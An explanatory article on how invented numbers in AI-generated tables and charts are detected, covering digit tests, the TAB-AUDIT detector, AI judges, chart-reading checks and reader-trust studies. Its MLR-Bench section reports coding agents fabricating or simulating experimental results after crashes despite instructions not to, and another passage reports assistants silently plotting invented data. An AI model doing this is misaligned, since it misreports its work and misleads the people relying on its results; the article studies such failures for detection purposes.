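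Filling a gap by subtraction can hide errors that a check would otherwise have found. In one Iowa county, a damaged page left one cell of a column unreadable. The other 75 figures added up to 12,354 and the printed total was 12,621, so a missing value of 267 would have completed the column. Zhou and Snyder left the cell blank, because an error in any other figure would have made 267 wrong while the column still added up. They calculate that a typical column completed this way would have nearly twice the error rate of an unchecked one.

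The value of a check therefore depends on where the total came from. If a model copied both the cells and the total from a document, a matching sum is evidence that it copied them correctly. If it calculated the total from its own cells, the sum tests only its addition. The finished table looks the same either way, but looking up a single official total can often show which happened. Arden's published total of 43.0 would expose the table that adds up to 55.9, but not a table from a model that knew the national total and invented a plausible split between gas, hydro and wind.

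## Are invented numbers in tables harder to spot?

No known study has tested whether people or software find the same invented figures harder to spot in a table than in prose. Tests on tables alone suggest that invented figures are hard to recognize by appearance. Three doctoral candidates who tried to tell invented results tables from genuine ones did only somewhat better than chance. A trained detector caught most papers with results invented by one model but missed most of those from a newer model. AI judges have done best when they had the correct answer or could see the work that produced the numbers.

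### What readers can see

Huang and colleagues collected 1,173 papers with invented results and 1,215 papers by human authors, all reporting experiments in natural language processing. To produce the invented papers, they gave GPT-4o (976 papers) or GPT-5.2 (197 papers) the abstracts of related recent papers and had it write a complete paper, including results tables, without running any experiment. The topics and rival methods in the invented papers come from real research.

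Three doctoral candidates in computer science then looked at 50 of the tables, half of them invented, in random order and without the surrounding papers. They labeled each table as AI-generated or human-written, with an AUC of 0.66.

Tan and colleagues compared detection methods by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen invented table gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose three invented tables score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The invented table scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an invented and a genuine table, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The full name is "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of invented tables caught against the share of genuine ones wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging a table changes.

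The human result is only a rough indication. With 25 tables of each kind, a standard approximation that ignores differences between the three readers gives a range of about 0.51 to 0.81. A journal reviewer would also have the rest of the paper. The readers were asked to say who wrote each table, not to find wrong numbers in it.

One of the GPT-5.2 tables shows why the task is hard. It compares four systems on combinations of English and Chinese:

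| System | EN→EN | EN→ZH | ZH→EN | ZH→ZH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (no retrieval) | 54.2 | 52.8 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| RAG | 67.5 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| RAG + LangControl | 68.1 | 66.8 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| ReaL-RAG | 68.4 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 67.1 |

All four averages are correct, and the supposedly new system wins every column by a believable margin. Another invented GPT-5.2 paper lists how many milliseconds each method takes for two steps, and all four totals are correct. Both tables would pass the arithmetic checks in the previous section.

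### The 2023 clinical dataset and digit tests

Statistical tests can reveal more than reading, at least in a large file. In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4, using its data analysis tool, had produced a fake clinical trial dataset. The dataset compared two kinds of corneal transplant and made one look better, as they had requested. *Nature* then asked two researchers at the University of Manchester to examine the file. They found many patients whose names didn't fit their recorded sex, no correlation between measurements before and after surgery, and too many ages ending in 7 or 8.

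The last clue came from a digit test. When numbers vary over a wide enough range, each last digit should appear about equally often. A common way to test this is to calculate

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

where *O* is how often a digit appears, *E* is how often it should appear, and the sum covers all ten digits. In a column of 300 ages, *E* is 30. If 7 and 8 appeared 50 times each and every other digit 25 times, χ² would be 33.3. Chance alone would produce a value that high only about once in 10,000 columns.

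For the same skew, χ² shrinks in proportion to the number of figures. A table of 56 figures would give about 6.2, which chance alone exceeds around 70% of the time. Digit tests are therefore much better suited to raw datasets than to the short tables people usually request from a chatbot.

First digits are even less useful, because the numbers that models write may already roughly follow Benford's law. Many genuine tables, such as test scores between 50 and 70, don't follow it. People also favor certain digits, so a failed test is a reason to examine the data rather than proof that an AI model invented it.

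### A detector trained on tables

A detector can combine many weak clues of this kind. Huang and colleagues' detector, TAB-AUDIT, starts from the idea that a model can imitate the labels of a typical results table from the many examples it has read, but has no experiment to supply the numbers. It works as follows:

1. The software makes three text versions of each table. One is complete, one has the labels with every number masked, and one has only the numbers, split into single digits.
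2. A separate "observer" model, such as GPT-2, reads each version. The software records how predictable the observer finds it.
3. The software compares the predictability of the digits with that of the labels.
4. It adds measures of the table's shape, such as the number of rows and columns, and of the numbers, such as how often values repeat and how many decimal places they have.
5. For each measure, it takes the median across all the tables in a paper. A classifier then turns the medians into a single score for the paper.

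The measure of predictability is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the observer gave to token *i* before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the observer was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If *z* is the perplexity of the digits minus that of the labels, the mismatch score is

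sign(*z*) × ln(1 + |*z*|)

If the digits have a perplexity of 12 and the labels have a perplexity of 5, *z* is 7 and the score is ln 8, or about 2.1. Huang and colleagues expected invented tables to score higher, because the numbers would look odd next to conventional labels.

The complete detector reached an AUROC of 0.987 on GPT-4o papers not seen in training. The table shows how well parts of it did on the same papers, with GPT-2 as the observer where one was needed.

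| What the detector used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mismatch between labels and digits | 0.637 |
| Predictability of the labels | 0.850 |
| Predictability of the digits | 0.890 |
| Digit and precision measures | 0.950 |
| Shape of the table | 0.963 |
| Everything | 0.987 |

The mismatch was the weakest feature when used alone, although the paper presents it as the key one. Using other observers raised its score only to 0.756 and 0.794. The shape of the tables, without any digits, was enough to identify most of the invented papers.

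The shape of the tables may also explain part of an apparent numerical pattern. The paper describes GPT-4o's tables as too regular. On average, 42% of their columns only rose or only fell, compared with 19% in human tables, and the most common value made up 20% of the numbers, compared with 11%. But a column with two different numbers always rises or falls, and in a table of five different numbers every value makes up 20%. GPT-4o's example table has just two rows, so smaller tables could produce both differences. Shape doesn't explain as easily why human tables averaged 1.6 decimal places and GPT-4o's averaged 1.0.

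On the GPT-5.2 papers, the AUROC fell to 0.883, and the share of papers the detector caught fell much further. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold to flag about 5% of human papers. At that threshold, the detector caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers but only 21.8% of the GPT-5.2 ones.

Much of the drop probably comes from features that reflect GPT-4o's habits. A simpler version of the detector, which used only the predictability measures with GPT-2 as observer, scored 0.884 on GPT-4o papers and 0.855 on GPT-5.2 papers. Adding the shape and number measures to the same type of classifier raised the GPT-4o score to 0.986 but lowered the GPT-5.2 score to 0.825. A detector would probably need retraining for each new generation of models.

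Even at its better catch rate, the detector would wrongly flag many genuine papers if invented ones are rare. If 100 papers in 10,000 had invented results, the detector would catch about 93 of them at its GPT-4o rate but also flag about 535 genuine papers, so only 15% of the flagged papers would be invented. At the GPT-5.2 rate, the share would be about 4%.

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and it flagged 17. A 5% false alarm rate would produce about 73 flags even if none of the papers were invented, so the 17 aren't evidence of fraud. The researchers describe them only as candidates for manual review. The detector may also miss one invented table among several genuine ones, because it takes the median across a paper's tables and a single table may barely affect the score.

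### Origin and falsehood

TAB-AUDIT estimates where a paper came from, but doesn't check whether any number is true. A table of invented results would get the same score even if the results happened to be right, and the score doesn't show which cells to distrust.

The test also can't separate invented results from AI authorship, because every paper with invented results came from an AI model and every paper in the comparison group came from human authors. A detector could therefore do well by recognising how a model lays out a table, even if it couldn't recognise invented numbers. Testing this would require papers in which an AI model wrote up real experiments and papers in which people made up their results, but the collection has neither.

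A chatbot may produce a table from official statistics and copy every figure correctly from the database. A detector of AI-written tables might still flag the table, even though none of its numbers are fabricated.

### Three levels of detectability

Some invented numbers also take more work to find than others. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* sorts them into three levels by the check required. Its models, all versions of Mistral-7B, wrote prose summaries of financial texts. Two annotators checked the automatic detector on 50 samples, with four model versions for each. The table gives the error rates where both annotators agreed.

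| Level | Example | Automatic check | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for amounts with a currency | 1.1% | 13.0% |
| Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion" | Compare bare amounts with the source | 46.6% | 3.8% |
| Covert-implicit | "revenue increased" | Look for unsupported claims about trends | 45.7% | 12.0% |

False alarms for implicit claims made the study's most careful model look the worst. The original model appeared to make unsupported implicit claims in 17.9% of its summaries, compared with 3.8% and 13.3% for two versions with financial training. But most of its flagged claims were fair paraphrases of the source, such as a statement that margins had remained stable, and its true rate was near zero, according to the paper. Eight of the nine confirmed false alarms for implicit claims came from this model.

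The detector also missed many bare amounts. The annotators confirmed 34 misses, 32 of them in responses to texts that contained no amounts. The automatic results had shown no invented bare amounts in any model's responses to those texts.

People found implicit claims difficult too. The annotators' agreement was 0.88 for overt numbers, 0.66 for bare amounts and 0.45 for implicit claims, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The detector's error rates leave out cases where the annotators disagreed and cover only 110 of the 200 judgements on implicit claims, so its real performance could be worse.

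Some of the invented figures would have been easy to find by comparing many summaries. The version with numeracy training wrote "USD 1011 million" in half its outputs, whatever the source was about. When the source reported that NVIDIA's data centre revenue had grown 142%, this version gave company revenue of $1.3 billion and growth of 11%. Both figures would look ordinary to someone who read only that summary.

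The study's levels suggest one way tables could be harder to check, although it didn't test tables. A table often gives the currency and scale once, in a heading such as "USD million", and the cell contains only "1,011". A search for currency symbols next to numbers would miss the amount in the cell, even though it would find it in a sentence.

### A cell without its headers

A table cell leaves out more than the currency. The sentence "Arden generated 43.0 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023" makes a complete claim that a checker can compare with a source. In a table, the cell contains only "43.0". The country is at the start of the row, the year at the top of the column, and the unit may be in the title. A note below the table may add that the figure is provisional.

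If a checker built for sentences receives the cell without these labels, it can test only whether the number appears somewhere in the source. The examples below apply that test to three changes to Arden's cell, assuming the source contains the correct table for all three invented countries.

| New value | What went wrong | Does the number appear in the source? |
|---|---|---|
| 41.2 | Arden's figure for 2022 | Yes |
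| 8.1 | Belmar's figure for 2023 | Yes |
| 44.7 | Invented | No |

The test catches the invented number but misses both misplaced ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses swaps like these to create training examples for a detector. Replacing a number with the one in the next column imitates picking the wrong year, and replacing it with the one in the next row imitates picking the wrong accounting item.

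An AI reviewer can miss misplaced cells even when it has the whole table and the source documents. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of information from ten documents and asked a language model to review it. They swapped the entries of two columns and swapped some rows, putting 40 cells in the wrong place. The model marked all 40 as correct and cited page numbers for them. It also accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. Many entries were text, but the swaps would work the same way in a table of statistics.

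Turning each cell into a full sentence before checking it would restore the missing context. A table covering seven countries over eight years would become 56 sentences, each with a country, year and unit. This works only if the software matches every cell with the right labels, which is difficult when headings span several columns or a scanned table has lost its layout.

*Beyond String Matching* (2026) addresses this concern in its instructions for AI judges of tables extracted from PDFs. The judge receives both the correct table and the extracted one, and decides whether a reader who saw only the extracted table could match every value to its row and column headings. Any ambiguous match counts as an error, even if all the digits are right.

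### AI judges and planted errors

A direct way to test an AI judge is to change one number in a correct table and check whether the judge detects the error, as Panda did with company accounts. Because only one number is changed, each success or failure can be traced to a known error. Panda also chose at random whether to raise or lower the number, so that the judges couldn't exploit a pattern in the errors.

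Invented numbers are easier to spot in accounts because many of the figures have to agree with one another. In a table of unrelated statistics, a judge without the source has much less evidence to use.

*FinRule-Bench* (2026) also plants errors in financial statements, but each one breaks a specific accounting principle. *FinRule-Bench* presents this as more realistic than making arbitrary changes. The choice affects what a test measures, because a judge that knows the accounting rules may still miss a wrong figure that breaks none of them.

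A judge can inspect a spreadsheet's formulas as well as its values. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 models on a spreadsheet for a computer chip factory with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 and ChatGPT 4.5 found 11, but Copilot and Gemini Flash Thinking found only four. The more advanced models were generally good at spotting formulas that referred to the wrong cells, but many models missed numerical anomalies that the researchers considered obvious. Because the test used a single spreadsheet, each error found adds about eight percentage points to a model's score, so small differences between models mean little.

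A formula can reveal a mistake even when the number looks right. *MBABench* (2026) describes a Claude agent that had to add up four quarters of a company's results but selected the wrong range. The quarterly values were so similar that the total still matched the expected figure. An AI judge found the mistake by reading the formula, which would be missing from a table pasted into a chat or a report.

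### Judges with and without the right answer

The errors in these tests are artificial, and a judge may do worse on the mistakes that models make on their own. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies "data referencing errors", where a model has the table but cites the wrong value, confuses rows or columns, or leaves out something it needs. On questions about Wikipedia tables, 5.7% of gpt-oss-20b's responses contained at least one such error, compared with 14.0% for Qwen3-8B and 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout.

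Yang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, but found that the response it was checking could bias it and cause it to miss errors. They therefore gave it the correct answer to each question, which helped it compare the response with the table more carefully. With this change, the judge was 92.67% accurate in a manual check.

That result may not hold in ordinary use, where the user doesn't know the answer. Even a correct final answer doesn't rule out a referencing error. Qwen3-8B reached the right answer in 47% of the responses that contained such an error. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to find these errors, and its average F1 score was 78.2%.

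Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested judges that were not given the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into web-page tables, scored its own output from 0 to 100, and then tried to improve it over seven rounds, giving eight versions of each table. Kim compared the judge's scores with a standard 0-to-1 measure of how closely each version matched the correct table in structure and content.

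On 476 financial tables, the judge gave both versions the same score in 49% of pairs of different versions, and in 42% of pairs that differed by at least 0.05 on the standard measure. When Kim repeated the scoring three times on identical input, all three scores agreed in only 69% of cases. Choosing the version with the highest score gave worse tables, on average, than keeping the first attempt. Judges from other model families used finer score gradations, but their rankings didn't follow the standard measure either.

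These results are a reason not to rely on a general quality score for a table, but they don't show how often a judge misses a wrong number. The standard measure also penalises differences in layout. In one case, the judge flagged a section label in an ordinary cell, and the revision moved it into a heading spanning the table. The revised table matched the correct one less closely, although some readers might prefer the new layout.

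### Access to the work behind the table

A judge may learn more from the work that produced a table than from the table itself. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had AI agents carry out machine learning research and write papers about it. They reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases, based on ten tasks all run by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of those tasks, the agent reported results from made-up or placeholder data instead of a completed experiment.

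In the agent's logs, this often happened after an experiment crashed or software was missing. The agent generated simulated results to fill the gap, even when it had been explicitly instructed not to fabricate anything.

Human reviewers noticed some of the problems from the papers alone. One pointed out that a method based on random sampling should have scored close to 0.5, but the paper gave 0.65. A reader who didn't know this would have had no reason to question the number. The AI judge, which could also read the code and logs, found more cases than the human reviewers did.

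The comparison doesn't show that AI judges are better than people at spotting invented numbers, because the reviewers mostly worked from the papers. The count of eight also came from the AI judge, so it isn't an independent measure of how many cases the judge caught. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two judge models, scored the agent's experiments noticeably higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It may have been lenient towards work by the same model, but the study doesn't test this.

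### Comparing tables with prose

Huang and colleagues also ran two existing detectors of AI-written prose on the tables in their collection, which is the nearest thing to a comparison between formats. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two related language models, had an AUROC of 0.683. A version of DetectGPT, which measures how small changes to a text affect its probability, had an AUROC of 0.397. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate human tables as more suspicious than invented ones.

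This shows that methods designed for prose don't transfer well to tables. We can't conclude from it that invented numbers are easier to find in prose, because the researchers didn't report how the same detectors did on the same papers' prose. Both methods are also designed to detect AI writing, and a paragraph can sound entirely human and still contain an invented number.

A direct test would plant the same wrong number in a table in one copy of a document and in a sentence in another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a design that could be adapted for this. AI reviewers receive a clean copy of a real scientific paper and three altered ones. Each altered copy contains four errors, one of them numerical. The numerical error is subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. The clean copy allows researchers to count false alarms as well as detected errors. Placing the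 numerical errors in tables for half of the papers and in sentences for the other half would show whether reviewers miss them more often in tables or in sentences.

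## How is a generated chart checked against its data?

Unlike a table, a chart shows many of its values only as the height of a bar or the position of a point, so a checker has to recover them before comparing them with the data. This is easy when a program drew the chart, because the exact numbers are in the program or its data file. When an image generator drew it, the checker has to measure the values from the picture, which introduces errors.

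### Code, invented data and images

AI systems produce charts in three main ways:

| How the system made the chart | What a checker can inspect | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Code that plots supplied data | Data file, code and chart | Wrong column, filter or axis |
| Code that plots data the model invented | Code and chart | Accurate drawing of invented numbers |
| Image generator | Image, and the prompt if available | Bars or labels that don't match the data |

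When the data was supplied, a checker can run the chart's code and compare the plotted values with the data file. *VisCodeBench* (2026) compares plotted values this way, using, for example, the coordinates of the top of each bar. Two experts rated 200 pairs of charts from the images alone. They tended to give higher scores than the direct comparison did, because they couldn't see small or hidden errors.

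Chart code can run without errors and still plot the data incorrectly. *RealChart2Code* (2026) tests models on complex, multi-panel charts based on real data. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models lose about half their performance*, Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1 rarely wrote invalid code in this test but sometimes put data series on the wrong axes.

If the model invented the data, the chart's code may use a typed list of values or a random-number generator instead of opening a file. A typed list isn't proof of fabrication, since the model may have copied it from a document. In a user study for *Raiven* (2026), a charting tool, several rival coding assistants couldn't read a file of three-dimensional data and plotted invented data without warning users. One participant worked for more than 20 minutes before noticing. Another received an artificial skull instead of the file's contents.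 Comparing these charts with their code would have revealed no mismatch.

### Charts based on web searches and long documents

Deep-research systems search the web and write long reports, often with charts. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research*, audited the numbers in charts from seven such systems on 100 topics. GPT-5.4 read the numbers from each chart image and compared them with the source the system had provided. If that source didn't show whether a number was correct, GPT-5.4 searched the web. A number counted as correct if it was within 10% of the source and had the right measure, unit, subject and period.

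| System | Correct | Wrong | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FECA (the researchers' own) | 86.1% | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 63.2% | 15.4% | 21.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.6% | 10.2% | 31.2% |
| TVIR | 37.4% | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| EvoScientist | 29.2% | 21.2% | 49.6% |
| Multimodal DeepResearcher | 9.7% | 13.5% | 76.8% |
| CogGen | 9.3% | 9.6% | 81.0% |

A number that GPT-5.4 couldn't find isn't necessarily fabricated, because the search may have missed the source or GPT-5.4 may have misread the chart. Misreading probably doesn't explain the differences between systems, though, because FECA's charts did best despite having the most numbers to read, about 21 each compared with four for OpenAI's. The five systems other than OpenAI's and Perplexity's all ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, so the large differences among them come from how they use the model.

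Yue and colleagues attribute unsupported values to the way most systems plan a chart before they know what data exists, then have to fill in the plan. In a typical system of this kind, 80.8% of plotted values still lacked support after a verification step. Keeping only the charts with full support cut the number of charts per report from 6.00 to 1.45. FECA can change the plan instead, for example by covering fewer years. Only 24.5% of its planned charts had enough data at first, but another 54.1% did after revision.

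Three annotators saw little difference between the two best systems. They compared reports on 20 topics and judged FECA's numbers more faithful on seven and OpenAI's on five, with eight ties.

Models also make many errors when the prompt contains the right document. In *DEEPCHART*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) set 1,482 tasks in which a model had to find values in a document, calculate new ones from them and write code to plot the result. They scored each step separately. The table shows average scores for eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the market reports, the researchers replaced four of the eight with models that can read images.

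| Material | Source values | Calculated values | Appearance of the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from scientific papers | 69.1 | 23.6 | 40.9 |
| Relevant tables from company filings | 38.5 | 24.9 | 42.1 |
| Complete company filings | 16.7 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| Market reports, as page images | 14.9 | 27.6 | 44.7 |

The appearance score covers whether the chart follows the instructions, shows the right kinds of data in the right places and is readable, so a neat chart of wrong numbers can score well. The researchers conclude that plausible charts often hide wrong data. These averages are consistent with that conclusion but don't show how many charts have the problem. The source scores may also be too low. On the market reports, models scored higher on calculated values than on the source values needed to calculate them, perhaps because they used some source values without listing them.

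### Measuring a bar

If only an image exists, the check has four steps:

1. Read the axes, and find two marks with known values.
2. Convert the position of each bar or point into a value.
3. Use the legend and labels to match each value to its series and category.
4. Compare the values with the reference, within a tolerance.

For an ordinary axis, the conversion is

value = *v*₁ + (*y* − *y*₁) × (*v*₂ − *v*₁) / (*y*₂ − *y*₁)

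where *y* is the position of the top of the bar, and the two axis marks have values *v*₁ and *v*₂ at positions *y*₁ and *y*₂. On a logarithmic axis, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

Suppose an image generator draws a bar for Arden's electricity generation in 2023 and prints the correct figure, 43.0, above it. Counting pixels down from the top of the image, the axis has 0 at pixel 500 and 50 at pixel 100, and the bar ends at pixel 188:

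value = 0 + (188 − 500) × (50 − 0) / (100 − 500) = 39.0

The bar is 4.0 terawatt-hours, or 32 pixels, too short, which is far more than the error in a careful measurement. A checker who compared only the printed label with the official figure would miss this. If the 2022 bar is drawn correctly at 41.2, the bars show generation falling in 2023 while the labels show it rising.

Other shapes need other conversions. A pie slice's share is its angle divided by 360 degrees. A bubble's area usually represents its value, so a bubble with twice the diameter represents four times the value.

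### Comparing the recovered table with the true one

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *DePlot*, introduced a score for this comparison called relative mapping similarity. DePlot itself is a small model that turns chart images into tables. The score treats a table as a collection of entries, each with a row label, a column label and a value. For a recovered entry and its true counterpart,

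similarity = (1 − label distance) × (1 − value distance)

The label distance is the number of single-character edits that would turn one label into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The value distance is the size of the error divided by the true value, capped at 1. Either distance becomes 1 if it exceeds a set limit.

Software pairs the entries by their labels and adds up the similarities. Precision is this sum divided by the number of recovered entries, and recall is the sum divided by the number of true entries. The final score is their harmonic mean. (The paper's printed formulas subtract both results from 1, which must be a slip, because a perfect table would then score 0.) Arden's bar has a value distance of 4.0/43.0, or 0.09. If its labels are right and the error is within the limit, its similarity is 0.91.

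An earlier score compared only the sets of numbers, so it would still be perfect if a chart of the three invented countries swapped Arden's 43.0 with Belmar's 8.1. Relative mapping similarity would be 0.40 at most. Liu and colleagues had six people rate 50 recovered tables. Relative mapping similarity had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, compared with 0.46 for the earlier score.

*SIMPLOT* (2024) points out that because the score relies on labels, it drops when a column heading is worded differently, even if every value is right. After the entries are paired, its alternative compares only their values.

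### Errors from reading the chart

A low score can mean that the chart is wrong or that the software misread it. In April and May 2026, Carstensen tested how well nine models read charts drawn by ordinary plotting software (*PlotPick*, 2026). The table gives F1 scores for four of them. ChartX and PlotQA are collections of artificial charts, and the PlotQA sample was mostly horizontal bar charts.

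| Model | ChartX, within 5% | PlotQA, within 5% | PlotQA, within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 89.2 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.4 | 74.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 89.0 | 56.7 | 31.7 |

If GPT-5.4 mini reads the charts and the tolerance is 1%, even correctly drawn charts like those in PlotQA would score only about 53. A wider tolerance hides some of the reading errors but also lets errors in the chart through. At 5%, a chart could show values of 20.0 and 22.0 as 21.0 and 20.9, reversing their order, and still pass.

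Models did better on charts with printed values, although many of the differences could be due to chance. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) notes that such charts let a model read the text instead of measuring the bars. This is useful for recovering data but bad for checking an image, because the model would return 43.0 for Arden's bar and miss the error. Covering the printed values would force the model to measure the bar, which is harder. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) found that on charts without printed values, models reliably recovered the table's structure but struggled with exact values.

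A checker can estimate the reading error by testing the same model on correct charts in a similar style. If the model recovers 95% of the values from the correct charts and 85% from the generated ones, about 89% of the generated values (0.85/0.95) were probably drawn correctly. This assumes both sets of charts are equally easy to read and that reading errors don't cancel out drawing errors.

The reference data can be wrong too. The first version of Carstensen's paper scored 427 of 529 PlotQA charts against the years in their category labels instead of the plotted values. He corrected the scores and withdrew the claim that every model had beaten DePlot on both collections.

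### Image generators

*IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image generators on 600 infographic prompts, each of which included the full data. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 5,259 yes-or-no questions about the results, such as whether the bars were in the right order. In the table, "data complete" means all required items appear without extras, and "sizes correct" covers how well sizes, colours and positions represent the values.

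| Model | All questions | Data complete | Sizes correct | Infographics with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 90% | 84% | 86% | 49% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 61% | 34% | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 55% | 38% | 48% | 12% |
| Average of all ten | 39% | 21% | 26% | 7% |

Some of the questions are about titles and decoration, so an infographic can fail even if all its numbers are right. But the models did worst on the data. One prompt asked for 15 bubbles showing the most visited websites, and Nano Banana Pro drew 16.

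The scores for sizes may be too high, because Gemini disagreed with human annotators on 12% of the questions about sizes, mostly by missing errors. It disagreed on only 2.5% of the questions about completeness.

*Factuality Matters* (2025) used a similar set of small questions for charts and other structured images, and also found that leading models struggled. Newer generators draw text well, which can make mistakes less obvious. In *TextCanvasBench* (2026), which tested models including GPT-Image-2, one image had perfectly legible words but changed a pricing unit to "per portion" when the prompt required more text.

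### Errors in captions

A model can also write a false caption for a correct chart. In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had people check 1,187 captions from six systems, including GPT-4V and Google's Bard. They found at least one factual error in 974 captions (82%) and in 52% of sentences. All six systems are now obsolete, so these rates don't apply to current models.

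The resulting dataset, CHOCOLATE, separates several kinds of caption errors. For a chart of falling voter turnout in the US, a caption might give a wrong percentage, name the wrong group, mention a group that isn't in the chart, describe the trend as rising, or call a gentle fall sharp. Several of these errors don't involve a number, so checking only the numbers would miss them.

GPT-4V and Bard made fewer errors on a set of charts that mostly had printed values, while three models trained specifically on charts did better on a set with simpler designs. The researchers suspect that GPT-4V and Bard relied on the printed numbers. The researchers' correction method converts the chart to a table, then compares the caption with the table. This works better than correcting the caption directly from the image, but any errors in reading the chart carry over to the correction. A checker who has the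 original data can skip the conversion.

Researchers have since tried to reduce such errors through training. *ChartCap* (2025) reports fewer hallucinations in models trained on its captions. Unreadable charts are another risk. In one example from *Losing the Plot* (2025), a model still tried to answer a question about a chart so damaged that people would struggle to read it.

### True data in a misleading chart

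A chart can mislead even if every value is correct. Suppose a bar chart shows Arden's generation rising from 41.2 to 43.0 on an axis that starts at 40. The second bar is 2.5 times as tall as the first, although generation rose by only 4.4%. The conversion formula would recover both values correctly, so the chart would pass a check against the data.

*ChartAttack* (2026) used AI models to make misleading charts by changing the design but not the data. These changes made people less accurate at answering questions about the charts. In *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025), Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues collected 2,604 real charts and labelled 12 types of misleading design, which were hard for current models and rule-based programs to detect.

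The same designs can mislead AI checkers. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) analysed more than 16,000 responses to 1,600 original and misleading charts, and found that even advanced models were often misled when given no warning. A check of the data can miss a misleading design, while a check of the design would pass a chart of invented numbers as long as the axis started at zero and the bars were in proportion.

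## Does a table or chart make readers trust its numbers more?

The evidence is mixed on whether readers trust numbers more when they see them in a chart or table. In one experiment, charts persuaded undecided readers slightly more than tables of the same data did. In the best-known experiment, even a trivial chart made a claim more believable, but other researchers repeated it four times and didn't find the same effect. No known study has tested whether people trust or check the same AI-generated numbers differently in a table than in prose.

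Georgia Tech quotes one of its visualisation researchers, Cindy Xiong, as saying that "people question things less if they see something that's visualized". The study that prompted the quotation was about how annotations change the conclusions people draw from a chart, which is a different question. If Xiong is right, there are at least four possible reasons:

- Charts may look scientific, whatever they contain.
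- Numbers in tables may look precise. A table usually gives every figure to the same number of decimal places, while a sentence can say "about 43".
- Readers may find a chart or table clear and take its clarity as a sign of accuracy.
- Readers may assume that someone must have collected the data before anyone could lay it out.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A purely decorative chart should raise trust if a scientific look is enough, but not if readers respond to clarity. Some of the extra trust in a clear chart might be justified, because readers who understand the numbers can judge them better. The assumption that someone collected the data should weaken once readers know that a model can produce a table without any data.

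### Trust, reliance and checking

Researchers measure at least three different things that they call trust. Stated trust is how much people say they trust an answer. Reliance is whether they accept the answer or act on it. Checking is whether they look for evidence, for instance by opening a source or asking how the model calculated a figure.

Readers' reported trust can change without a change in their reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in AI answers about research papers to supporting evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in reliance.

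*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared different ways of showing people how uncertain a model was. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They also said they relied on the AI more, but they didn't agree with it more often. Measuring only agreement would have missed the drop in checking.

More trust doesn't necessarily mean better or worse judgement. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave three groups different kinds of supporting information for judging AI answers. The group whose information came from a language model accepted the most answers and trusted the AI most, but the accuracy of the groups' judgements didn't differ significantly.

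Most research on charts measures only stated trust or belief. *Vistrust* (Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2023) points out that many studies ask a single question, such as how trustworthy a graph is, without defining trust, so each participant has to decide what the question means.

### Trivial charts

Tal and Wansink (2014) ran the best-known experiments on whether a chart makes a claim more believable. Tal describes them in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In the first experiment, 61 people recruited online read that a new drug had reduced the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47%. About half of them also saw a bar chart of those two numbers.

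| | Text only | Text and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of effectiveness, from 1 to 9 | 6.12 | 6.83 |
| Said the drug would reduce illness | 67.7% | 96.6% |

The large difference in the second row comes from two small groups. The percentages match 21 of 31 people in the first group and 28 of 29 in the second. If the chart had made no difference, about eight fewer people in the second group would have said yes.

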